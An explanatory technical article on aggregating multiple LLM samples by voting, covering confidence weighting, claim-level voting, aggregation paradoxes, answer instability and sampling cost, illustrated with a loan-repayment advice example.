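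Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10. The difference of 5.86 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.60 to 9.94, so the margin carries some information about correctness. Among answers to the same question, the average difference was −1.42 points, with an interval from −5.01 to 2.15, which includes zero. High margins were more common on questions that the model tended to get right, but there was no sign that they indicated which of several conflicting answers to trust, which is what a vote needs because it only compares answers to the same question.

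This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The letter's probability then shows how firmly the reasoning led to that option, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

This finding rests on one small model, since the data from a second could not support a comparison. The paper also did not run a weighted vote, and it acknowledges that a more complex rule might still make use of the margin. P(True) did better within questions, but it requires a separate prompt after the complete response. The result is therefore evidence against weighting votes by the answer token's probability, but not against using other kinds of confidence.

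Althoubi tested seven methods of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question, and found little benefit from any of them. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat an unweighted vote after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and unweighted votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

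Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 problems, so a gain of the size Taubenfeld and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected on any one of them. But on the largest benchmark, the average improvement was only 0.15 percentage points. Together, the two studies suggest that weighting has a small effect at best on questions with known answers, and that the effect depends on the model and the tuning.

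A confidence signal can also reverse direction. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines six signals to predict whether an answer is right. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient for the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was therefore more likely to be wrong, given the other signals. If votes are weighted by this probability, switching on reasoning could make the result worse.

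### Summing confidence over clusters

One way to weight votes on free text is to group the answers by meaning and add up the confidence in each group. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions whose answers vary in wording. Its method starts ten responses with different first tokens and continues each with the most probable token at every step, rather than sampling at random. If a token's probability falls below a threshold, the method goes back and tries alternatives from that point. It then adds "So the answer is:" to each response, and the model writes a short final answer.

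The confidence score of response $i$ is

$$c_i = \frac{\log(1 + R_i)}{\max_k \log(1 + R_k)} \times \frac{1}{A_i}\sum_{t=1}^{A_i}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $A_i$ is the number in the final answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at step $t$. The second factor is high when the model has a clear favorite at each step of the final answer. The first rewards longer reasoning. If the longest response has 400 tokens of reasoning, one with 100 loses 23% of its score, although a short case for repaying a loan may be as good as a long case for investing.

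The method groups the final answers by greedy clustering, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold. The score of cluster $G_j$ is

$$C_j = \sum_{i \in G_j} c_i$$

and the method returns the first answer in the highest-scoring cluster. With the confidences from the loan example and one cluster per plan, investing scores 2.4, repaying in full 2.0 and the mixed plans 1.8. Investing wins again, and this time there is no temperature to adjust. But adding up raw scores is also a choice about how much confidence should count compared with the number of votes.

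On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Luo and colleagues counted how often Gemma-7B's response contained the reference answer. The full method scored 54.6%, compared with 42.8% for a single greedy response and 41.9% for the most confident response without any clustering. This comparison shows that clustering helps, but not what the weights add to a plain count of each cluster's members. Most of the gain also depended on how the method generates responses, since the score was only 45.0% with ordinary random samples at a temperature of 0.7.

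The answers in these tests are short, such as a phrase from a passage or the category "historical wars". The closing prompt, if applied to A8, might produce "keep a reserve and repay part of the loan", without the amounts or the reasons. The confidence score would then measure how predictable that one sentence was.

Another approach measures agreement between responses by comparing which of the network's internal units were active during each one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, where they warn that token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness after post-training. Because the method does not compare texts, it needs no sameness rule. Its results on code were mixed. The version that did best overall raised Qwen3-4B's score on one programming benchmark from 96.0% to 98.2%, but lowered another model's score on the same benchmark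 from 92.1% to 89.6%.

### What confidence means without an answer key

If a model gives an answer to a math problem a confidence of 0.8, anyone can check that number by collecting many such answers and seeing whether about 80% are right. For A5, which recommends investing, it is unclear what the 0.8 refers to. It could be the probability that the investments will earn more than 5%, that the plan suits this person, or that a financial adviser would approve of it. These probabilities could differ, and asking the model how confident it is in the advice does not determine which one it reports.

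Token probabilities are a flawed measure of confidence because they reflect how predictable the wording was, and familiar advice in standard phrases is easy to predict. In the GPQA study, the average response had about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. The average uncertainty over the whole response was almost the same with or without the answer token, so it mostly reflected the surrounding prose. Advice has no single answer token to examine separately.

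Without right answers, there are also no pairs of right and wrong samples for testing whether a score ranks advice correctly. One could instead tune the weights to match ratings by financial advisers. The weights would then reflect what advisers prefer, which may be a reasonable aim, but this would require ratings for many questions, and the method would no longer rely on the model's samples alone.

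Confidence may still help identify careless answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had two doctoral students look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the confidence scores. The students found such signs in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. Leaving out a necessary calculation was strongly associated with low confidence, while wavering between several options was not. A low score might therefore be a reason to check whether a sample has worked out the £600 of interest on the loan. The score would be less useful for choosing between repaying and investing, because the calculations can be correct on both sides.

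## Voting on separate recommendations instead of whole answers

A vote on whole answers keeps or discards everything in a response together, including a good paragraph that happens to stand next to a bad one. Claim-level voting counts the support for each separate statement or recommendation. It splits the samples into statements, groups the equivalent ones, keeps those with enough support and writes one answer from them. If $S_i$ is the set of statements in sample $i$, the support for a statement $c$ is

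$$\text{support}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(c \in S_i)$$

and a threshold sets how much support is enough.

USC, ModeX and Embedding-Based Agreement all select an existing sample, so the user receives a text that the model wrote in one go. Claim-level voting composes a new text, which can contain more good advice than any single sample but can also contain a plan that appears in no sample.

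### Atomic Self-Consistency

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, drew 50 samples per question from ChatGPT and from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They treated each sentence as one statement because splitting every sample into single facts with a language model would have cost too much. They then grouped the sentences by agglomerative clustering of their embeddings and dropped every cluster below a minimum size. Finally, they put the longest sentence from each remaining cluster into a new prompt, and the same model used these to write the final answer.

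The table gives results for ChatGPT. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and its score is the share of reference answers that appear in the response. ELI5 has how and why questions from Reddit, and its score is the share of reference claims that the response supports. QAMPARI asks for lists, so its scores are precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the list includes).

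| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI, precision | QAMPARI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 37.1% | 18.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| USC | 37.9% | 18.8% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Sample with the best-supported statements | 39.1% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency | 44.1% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Random clusters, then rewriting | 42.6% | not reported | 11.9% | 10.1% |

The methods in the third and fourth rows use the same clusters, but one selects the sample whose statements have the most total support and the other composes a new answer. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of composing, which improved results on all three benchmarks, most of all on ASQA.

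The last row separates the effect of combining clusters from the effect of voting on them. On ASQA, answers built from randomly chosen clusters scored 5.5 points higher than a single sample, and voting, which chooses clusters by size, added only 1.5 more. Most of the gain on ASQA therefore came from putting more material into the answer. On QAMPARI, where single samples contain many more false items, choosing clusters at random halved the precision, so voting was essential.

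The ELI5 score is the closest of these to a score for advice, but it measures only what a response includes, so false or contradictory statements don't lower it. The composed answers were also longer, averaging 164 words compared with 104 for single samples. Length alone is not enough for a high score, though, since the longest of the 50 samples scored only 37.8% on ASQA. The rewriting prompt for ASQA also includes the instruction to "add any missing details", so the final text may contain statements that were rejected in the vote or never voted on.

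*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses such clusters for training. It raises a sample's score for each statement in a large cluster, lowers it for each statement in a small one, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring samples.

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) cuts responses into pieces smaller than sentences. It uses an algorithm for aligning biological sequences to find runs of words that five responses share, and a second model groups the passages between those runs by meaning. The method joins the pieces that occur in a set fraction of the responses, and the second model repairs the grammar. On biographies, the method gave a better balance between accuracy and number of facts than Atomic Self-Consistency did.

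It also used 82% fewer tokens from the second model than a method from *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), which has a model extract every claim. The average biography contained fewer true facts (19 instead of 27) but also fewer false ones (9 instead of 21). Ghosh and colleagues recommend joining pieces in this way when the parts of a response can stand independently, and warn that it may not suit step-by-step reasoning. Facts about a person can stand independently more easily than the parts of a plan for £20,000 can.

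### Composing without a count

In Fine-Grained Self-Consistency, the model does the splitting, grouping and counting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, put five samples into one prompt and had the model extract their main consensus and write a final response from it. On a programming benchmark, GPT-4 scored 82.5% with a random sample, 86.1% with USC and 87.1% with the new method. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 91.3% with the new method and 88.8% with an ordinary vote, but GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better with the ordinary vote. As with USC, performance can fall with too many samples, as GPT-4's did when the prompt contained 16.

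When all five sampled programs were wrong, GPT-4 still wrote a correct one in 2.2% of cases, which would be impossible by selecting one of the five. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 combining correct parts of different samples. The model may also have solved the problem from scratch, since it was writing a new program.

One of their examples suggests that the model does not closely track how many samples support each point. Five samples summarize an article about tennis player Andy Murray's wedding. Three mention that it takes place on Saturday, and only one calls him a two-time Grand Slam champion. The composed summary includes the championships but leaves out the day, which the reference summary includes. A reader of composed advice would likewise be unable to tell whether a recommendation had three votes or one.

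### Voting one sentence at a time

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, vote while the model is still writing. Their method, Sample & Select, draws five candidates for the first sentence and adds the winner to the text. It then draws five candidates for the second sentence, each of which continues from the chosen first one, and repeats this until the response ends. If candidate $s_i$ has the words $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^{m_i}$, its score is

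$$\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(w_i^j \in s_k)$$

which is the number of candidates that contain each of its words, averaged over the words. With $n = 5$, a sentence scores 5 if all its words occur in every candidate and 1 if no other candidate shares any of them.

The tests used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from a second collection, XSum. For Llama 2, an automatic measure of whether the article supports the summary rose from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619 on the first collection. Human raters saw smaller differences. On the first collection, they found no error in 74.7% of their ratings of the method's summaries, compared with 69.0% for beam search, a standard method that follows several likely continuations at once. On XSum the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%.

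The sentences have to build on one another. When the model instead wrote five complete summaries first and the method then chose each sentence from them by the same score, the share of unsupported sentences on the first collection rose from 4.6% to 12.1%.

For the loan question, building on earlier sentences would help keep the advice coherent, because a response that opens with full repayment will probably go on to explain it. It would also give the first sentence great influence. If "Repay the loan in full" wins the opening vote, all later candidates start from it, and the case for investing may never come up again.

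*Integrative Decoding* takes the same idea down to single tokens. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) gives the model several prompts at once, each containing the question and a different earlier sample $r_j$. At each step it adds up the log-probabilities and picks

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j} \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, x, r_j)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Every prompt then continues with the same token. There is no need to define a statement, but the method requires access to token probabilities.

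### A plan that only two samples gave

Suppose six of the ten answers about the loan recommend a cash reserve. A8 and A9 build their plan around it, and A1, A2, A5 and A6 mention it in passing. The separate recommendations then have the following support.

| Recommendation | Samples | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Repay at least part of the loan now | A1–A4, A8–A10 | 7 |
| Keep a cash reserve | A1, A2, A5, A6, A8, A9 | 6 |
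| Repay the loan in full now | A1–A4 | 4 |
| Invest some of the money now | A5–A7, A10 | 4 |

With a majority threshold, the first two recommendations pass, and the combined advice is to keep a reserve and repay part of the loan. Only A8 and A9 gave that plan. Four of the seven votes for repaying "at least part" came from samples that recommended repaying everything, and the rewriting step can easily turn "at least part" into "part". The combined advice may still be sensible, but it does not have the support of six or seven samples.

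Lowering the threshold to four votes makes the mismatch worse. All four recommendations then pass. They are compatible, since £20,000 is enough to repay £12,000, hold some cash and invest the rest, but none of the ten samples included all four.

Counting votes for each statement also favors vague statements. Any sample that recommends full repayment also counts as a vote for repaying at least part, so the weaker statement can never have fewer votes than the stronger one. The amounts, which the person needs to act, are the most specific part of the advice and the least likely to reach a majority.

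*EPPC-OASIS* (2026) uses a majority threshold to label messages between patients and their care providers, keeping a pair of labels if it appears in at least half of the samples. Labels for separate passages don't have to form a plan, but recommendations for using the same £20,000 compete for the money, so support for each one is little evidence of support for the combination.

### Majorities that contradict each other

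The samples may also include reasons, and the majorities on those reasons can contradict the majority recommendation. Suppose everyone accepts that investing is right only if returns will beat 5% and the person can bear losses. Three new samples, B1 to B3, contain the following judgments on the two premises.

| Sample | Returns will beat 5% | The person can bear losses | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
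| B1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | Yes | No | No |
| B3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sample is consistent, but voting on each statement separately gives an inconsistent result. Both conditions for investing pass two to one, while investing itself fails by the same margin.

This is the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces its modern study to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts with several judges, though versions of it date back to 1922. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Each point may have majority support even though most judges reject liability.

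The court can vote on the premises and infer the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Ordinary self-consistency is conclusion-based because it counts final answers and ignores the reasoning. For B1 to B3, the result is to invest under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one.

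Voting on premises can recover a right answer that most samples miss. Suppose investing is right, and each sample has a 70% chance of judging each of the two premises correctly, independently of the other. Only 49% of samples get both right and recommend investing, so with many samples the vote on the conclusion narrowly fails. But each premise gets about 70% of the votes, so voting on the premises leads to the right recommendation.

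Neither procedure is better in general, because shared mistakes can reverse the advantage. If 80% of samples wrongly state that the person can bear losses, and 60% predict returns above 5%, the premise vote leads to a recommendation to invest. If the two judgments are independent, only 48% of the samples recommend investing, so the conclusion vote produces the right advice, though partly by luck.

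Separating the premises helps with advice because it identifies what to ask the person, such as whether they can bear losses. It also takes more work, because someone would have to prompt the model for a verdict on each premise. A5, for example, might recommend investing without mentioning losses, and counting that omission as a "no" would be a mistake.

A better way of counting votes cannot remove the problem completely. List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no method of combining judgments can satisfy a particular set of reasonable conditions when the statements include two premises and their conjunction. Applied to samples, the conditions are that the method must accept any combination of individually consistent samples and count them all equally. It must decide each statement only by the votes on that statement, using the same rule for every statement. It must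 also always return a complete and consistent set of judgments.

Many sets of samples produce no contradictions, and the theorem does not show that contradictions are common or which procedure is more likely to reach the truth. It also does not rule out methods that drop one of its conditions. The premise-based procedure drops the uniform rule, since it infers the conclusion instead of counting votes for it.

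A higher threshold can prevent contradictory results, but it gives up completeness. Suppose that "returns will beat 5%", "the person can bear losses" and "do not invest" each need more than two-thirds of the votes. If all three passed, fewer than a third of the samples would reject each one, so at least one sample would have to accept all three, which no consistent sample can do. But at this threshold, the vote on B1 to B3 accepts none of the three statements and gives the person no answer. With four premises instead of two, each statement would need more than 80% of the votes.

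### Recommendations without their conditions

Splitting an answer can separate a recommendation from a condition it depends on. Suppose A5 recommends investing if the person's job is secure, A6 if they won't need the money for five years, and A7 if they have no other debts. After splitting, "invest" has three votes and each condition has one. A threshold of three votes keeps the recommendation and removes every condition, although no answer recommended investing unconditionally.

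Fact-checkers face the same problem. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), the claim "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs the addition "In the US". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that a claim make sense on its own and mean the same as it did in context. By that standard, "invest if your job is secure" has to stay in one piece, because splitting it would lose the condition. But keeping the conditions splits the vote, since A5, A6 and A7 then make three different recommendations with one vote each.

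*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* acknowledges that it may not always be possible to separate claims from their context. In tests on software requirements, *ReqGenX* (2026) found that under 3% of the statements models produced were unsupported by the source in most cases, but that splitting a document did not guarantee that all of its content was kept.

One remedy is to record which statements depend on which. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof in which "$p^2$ is even" is valid only if the earlier step "$p^2 = 2q^2$" remains. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of such dependencies in solutions to math problems. They scored each step by how often it appeared in five other responses, and removed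 a step if anything it depended on was missing.

They then gave the remaining steps back to the model to complete. Under the strictest setting, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when they filtered each step separately. The method did not work on biographies, because their facts have no natural order of dependence. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions. The dependencies in advice are less clear than those in a proof. On A5, the method would remove "invest" along with its condition. That is safer than recommending investing without the condition, though the person might have preferred to keep both.

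### Rare warnings

Suppose only A1 warns that the loan may carry an early repayment charge, which could cancel out much of the £600 saved in interest. The warning matters to everyone considering repayment, but its one vote out of ten would fall below almost any threshold.

Such a loss is more likely with voting than with a single sample. If the model includes the warning in 10% of its responses, a single sample has a 10% chance of containing it, but the chance that at least six of ten samples contain it is about 1 in 7,000. If nine of the ten samples don't mention the charge, the formula counts those omissions as rejections.

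The obvious solution is to lower the threshold for warnings. If one mention is enough, the warning appears 65% of the time. False or irrelevant warnings get through just as easily, but checking a loan agreement takes a few minutes, while missing a charge could cost hundreds of pounds. That difference is a good reason to set a lower threshold for warnings, provided that they can be reliably distinguished from ordinary recommendations.

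On factual questions, keeping more items raised recall but lowered precision. Thirukovalluru and colleagues also tried choosing clusters by checking them against Wikipedia, which kept far more items on QAMPARI. Recall rose from 20.5% to 29.8%, while precision fell from 23.0% to 13.4%. They suggest using the vote for statements with many mentions and a separate check for those with few, because low frequency alone does not show whether a statement is right. Because of the cost, they did not test this combination.

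Another option is to start from one complete answer and use the vote only to correct and extend it. *EPPC-OASIS* tests a version that keeps every passage found by greedy decoding, corrects some of their labels and adds the labels that voting found. A warning in the starting answer would then be kept, but one that appears only in another sample would still need enough votes to be added.

A final consistency check can catch contradictions such as the one between B1, B2 and B3, but it cannot determine which statement to drop. In *EdgeJury* (2026), a model compares each claim in the final answer with the earlier candidate answers. One contradiction is enough to mark a claim as contradicted, however many candidates support it. This keeps a minority objection from being outvoted, but the check labels the answer without changing it. It also examines only the claims that the answer contains, so it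 would miss an omitted warning about charges, because the advice to repay the loan is consistent without that warning.

Checks can even remove minority answers that are right. Ghosh and colleagues had models look for errors where five math solutions diverged and discard the faulty solutions. This beat an ordinary vote on MATH by 6 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 2 for Qwen2.5-72B. But every time the method failed despite having a correct solution available, it had discarded all the correct ones. They examined 25 of these failures, in which an average of only 1.3 of the five solutions were correct. To protect a rare warning, a check would have to judge it on its merits, for example by looking up the terms of the loan.

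## Split votes and the cost of settling them

Of the ten answers about the loan, four recommended repaying it in full, three recommended investing, and three recommended mixed plans. One sample could have changed the result. If A4 had recommended investing instead of repaying, investing would have won by four votes to three. Without A4, all three options would have tied.

### Breaking ties

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, when responses tied for the most votes, the ordinary vote returned the one that came first in the list. The samples are independent, so this is as good as choosing at random if the software lists them in the order it requested them. If it listed them in the order they finished, short answers would win more ties. USC has no fixed rule for ties and may choose between tied responses by their format.

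Another simple option is to break ties alphabetically. This gives the same winner whenever the count is the same, but "invest" would beat "repay" in every tie and for every user. Choi and Li use the similarity scores instead. When ModeX splits the samples into two groups of equal size, it keeps the group with the greater total similarity. Between investing and the mixed plans, this would probably favor investing, because A5 to A7 give the same advice for the same reason, while A10 differs from A8 and A9.

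A method can also leave a tie unresolved. The training method in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* looks for evidence that favors one answer over another. If two answers tie, it requests up to two more tests, and if they still tie, it gives no reward. Skipping one question out of thousands does little harm in training, but the person with the loan needs an answer to their one question.

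Ties are common in small votes. If a model recommends three plans 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, about 16% of ten-sample votes end in a tie for first place. An odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are two possible answers. With three answers, nine samples can split 4–4–1.

### How stable a voted answer is

Suppose the model's true shares, meaning those it would give over unlimited samples, are 40% for repaying in full, 30% for investing and 30% for a mixed plan. Any vote is a small random sample from these shares, so a rival can overtake the leader by chance. To find how often a given rival does, we can score each sample +1 if it supports the leader, −1 if it supports the rival and 0 otherwise.

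Let $p_1$ be the leader's true share, $p_2$ the rival's, and $d = p_1 - p_2$ the margin. The average score is $d$. The squared score is 1 for a vote for either of the two plans, so its average is $p_1 + p_2$, and the variance is $p_1 + p_2 - d^2$. After $N$ independent samples, the total score has a mean of $Nd$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N(p_1 + p_2 - d^2)}$. The rival leads when the total is below zero. If $N$ is not too small, the total roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives the probability

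$$P(\text{rival leads}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{-d\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{p_1 + p_2 - d^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Setting the result to 5% and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2\,(p_1 + p_2 - d^2)}{d^2}$$

The margin appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples.

| True shares of leader and rival | Rival leads, 10 samples | Rival leads, 40 samples | Samples needed for 5% |
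|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 8% | 0.3% | 15 |
| 50% and 30% | 23% | 7% | 52 |
| 40% and 30% | 35% | 22% | about 187 |
| 34% and 32% | 47% | 44% | about 4,460 |

These figures assume one competing plan, but the loan question has two. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, a vote of ten picks the most common plan only about half the time, even if we break ties at random. Two separate votes of ten would recommend the same plan 37% of the time, compared with 34% for two single samples, so voting barely makes the advice more consistent. With 40 samples per vote, two votes would still disagree about half the time.

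In practice nobody knows the true shares. Four votes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share, so a count of 4–3–3 cannot show whether the model recommends one plan slightly more often than the rest or a different plan much more often. The formula also assumes that the model and the rule for deciding which answers are the same don't change between votes.

### How often recommendations change

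Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often three leading models of 2024 changed their verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. They took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented, so that both sides had serious arguments. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party. It also changed the names, since the other models had almost certainly seen the original cases in training. For each case, the researchers asked each model 20 times which party should win, with the temperature set to zero.

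| Model | Questions with at least one reversal in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

This test is strict because it counts a question as unstable whether its runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. Two runs chosen at random would disagree 10% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers, and a vote over a few samples would usually have settled those.

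A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had favored opposite parties and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair differed only in how they weighed the same arguments. Voting therefore had no mistakes to filter out in these pairs and could only show which weighting the model produced more often. Which questions were unstable depended mostly on the model. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce.

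The table also shows that more stable verdicts are not necessarily more correct. Claude 3.5's verdicts changed on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o's, but both models agreed with the courts a little more than half the time. A program that always chose the first party would be perfectly stable. Similarly, taking more samples makes the vote settle on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is good.

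In a medical study, newer models gave more consistent answers than older ones. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Two physicians had to approve every case. Twelve models gave free-text advice on each case ten times at a temperature of 1, and another model extracted the choice from each answer. The researchers also asked 25 physicians to choose between the recommendations.

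Eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had more than 70% support, and their median level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians (average correlation −0.005). On medical questions like these, a split vote would be rare, and a unanimous one would not show that doctors agree.

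Newer models may not fully explain the steadier answers, because the legal and medical studies also used different questions. Consistency also varied widely in other medical tests. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, describes a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated a query. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

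Repeated moral judgments show a similar range. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that answers to identical prompts, collected days or weeks apart, agreed 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 85.6% for a model called Luna. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that scenarios whose verdicts varied were more likely to get a different verdict after a change in the prompt (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model). A split vote may therefore be a sign that the advice also depends on how the person phrased the question.

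Bakshi and colleagues found that repeating a financial prompt changed the recommended share of stocks by only a few percentage points. Shifts this small rarely amount to opposite advice, but they might for the person with the loan if the model's recommendation were close to the point where it would switch from one option to the other.

Averages can hide unstable questions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of responses ten times each at a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The average disagreement over all 50 pairs was only 6.4%. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the average rate of change over ten such runs was 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 6.4% for GPT-5.2. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested two OpenAI models as judges, a majority vote needed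 11 runs on average for a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. The formula suggests that the closest questions would need far more.

### What the samples cost

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and, at a higher rate, for those it writes. Suppose the prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and an answer about the loan has 1,500 tokens. One answer then costs $0.03, ten cost $0.30 and 64 cost $1.92. The question is so short that reading it costs almost nothing.

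USC adds a call in which the model reads all the samples. For ten answers, that call uses 15,000 input tokens, which cost $0.06, and the one-line reply costs almost nothing. Comparing embeddings is usually cheaper, and ModeX needs no additional model. With any of these methods, generating the samples accounts for most of the cost. Chen and colleagues consider about eight samples a good balance between accuracy and cost for USC.

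Hidden reasoning can cost more than the visible advice because providers generally charge for it as output. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,500-token answer, the price triples to $0.09 per answer, or $0.90 for ten. The model may also reason before naming its choice in a USC call.

At $0.03 per answer, the 187 samples needed to keep a given rival's chance of leading at 5% would cost $5.61. If the shares were 34% and 32%, the same certainty would cost about $134. Even then, the person would learn only that the model recommends one plan slightly more often than another, which is a weak basis for a decision about £20,000.

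### Stopping early

Many votes don't need a fixed number of samples. If the first few answers agree, more of them will probably not change the winner. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, draw samples one at a time and stop when there is enough evidence that the current leader is truly the most common answer. They measure this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the observed votes are if the leader is truly the most common answer and if it is not. They approximate it as

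$$\text{BF} \approx s \cdot \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $s$ is the number of different answers so far, and $P$ is the probability that the leader is the most common answer, given the votes. The factor $s$ adjusts for how unlikely any one of several answers is to be the most common before the vote starts. To estimate $P$, the software draws 1,000 possible sets of true shares that fit the counts and checks how often the leader comes first. It reserves a little probability for answers that have not yet appeared. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of samples reaches a maximum.

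With the paper's settings, four identical answers in a row give a Bayes factor of about 200, enough to pass a threshold of 100. After the ten votes on the loan, the probability that repaying in full is truly the most common plan is about 48%. That gives a Bayes factor of only about 2.7, so the software would keep sampling.

According to Komiyama and colleagues, an earlier method, Adaptive-Consistency, bases its decision on only the two leading answers. If every true share is equally likely beforehand, a lead of four votes to three gives a 64% chance that the leader is truly ahead of that rival. This is higher than 48% because the method ignores the third plan, which also has three votes.

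On a set of competition math problems, the Bayes-factor rule needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of always taking ten, and about ten to match that of always taking 100. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that it reduced computation by a factor of two to five. It reduced tokens by less than it reduced samples, because it tends to stop early on easy problems, whose answers are often short.

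Split questions cost the most under this rule because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. With a threshold of 100 and a maximum of 100 samples, a unanimous question takes four samples and costs $0.12. A question with true shares of 34% and 32% would probably reach the maximum and cost $3.00, and the 32% answer would still be ahead about 40% of the time. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule finds the most common answer if the threshold and the maximum are high enough and there is no exact tie for first place.

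The rule can also stop too soon. If the model gives three different answers 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the first four samples will all agree about 4% of the time. The software would then report a unanimous vote despite the three-way split.

ModeX-Lite, a variant of ModeX, saves computation by stopping some samples early. It starts all the samples at once and compares the unfinished texts every 100 tokens. If they split clearly into two groups, it stops generating the smaller group. When the remaining texts are complete, it returns the most typical one. Choi and Li designed it after finding that, on math problems, they could often identify good samples before half of the text was written.

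On news summaries with Qwen2.5-7B, a single sample took 5.5 seconds, while ModeX-Lite took 7.2 seconds with 4 samples and 9.1 with 16. Having a separate model judge the candidates took 10.7 seconds. Choi and Li do not give a time for ModeX without pruning, so we can't tell how much time pruning saved. ModeX-Lite is fast partly because the samples are written in parallel, which reduces waiting time but not the number of tokens. With 16 samples, ModeX-Lite scored slightly higher than ModeX on summaries but 2.7 to 4 points lower on math.

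Pruning carries a particular risk for advice. Suppose ModeX-Lite drops the four answers for full repayment after 100 tokens, as ModeX did in the earlier example, and drops three more after 200. It writes about 5,500 tokens instead of 15,000, which cuts the cost from $0.30 to $0.11. But it has removed the most common plan before the reasons for it appeared, and the three remaining answers no longer show how the original ten were divided.

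### What to do with a split vote

When the votes split, returning the winning answer without comment, as USC does, takes the least computation, but the person with the loan might get different advice if they asked again tomorrow.

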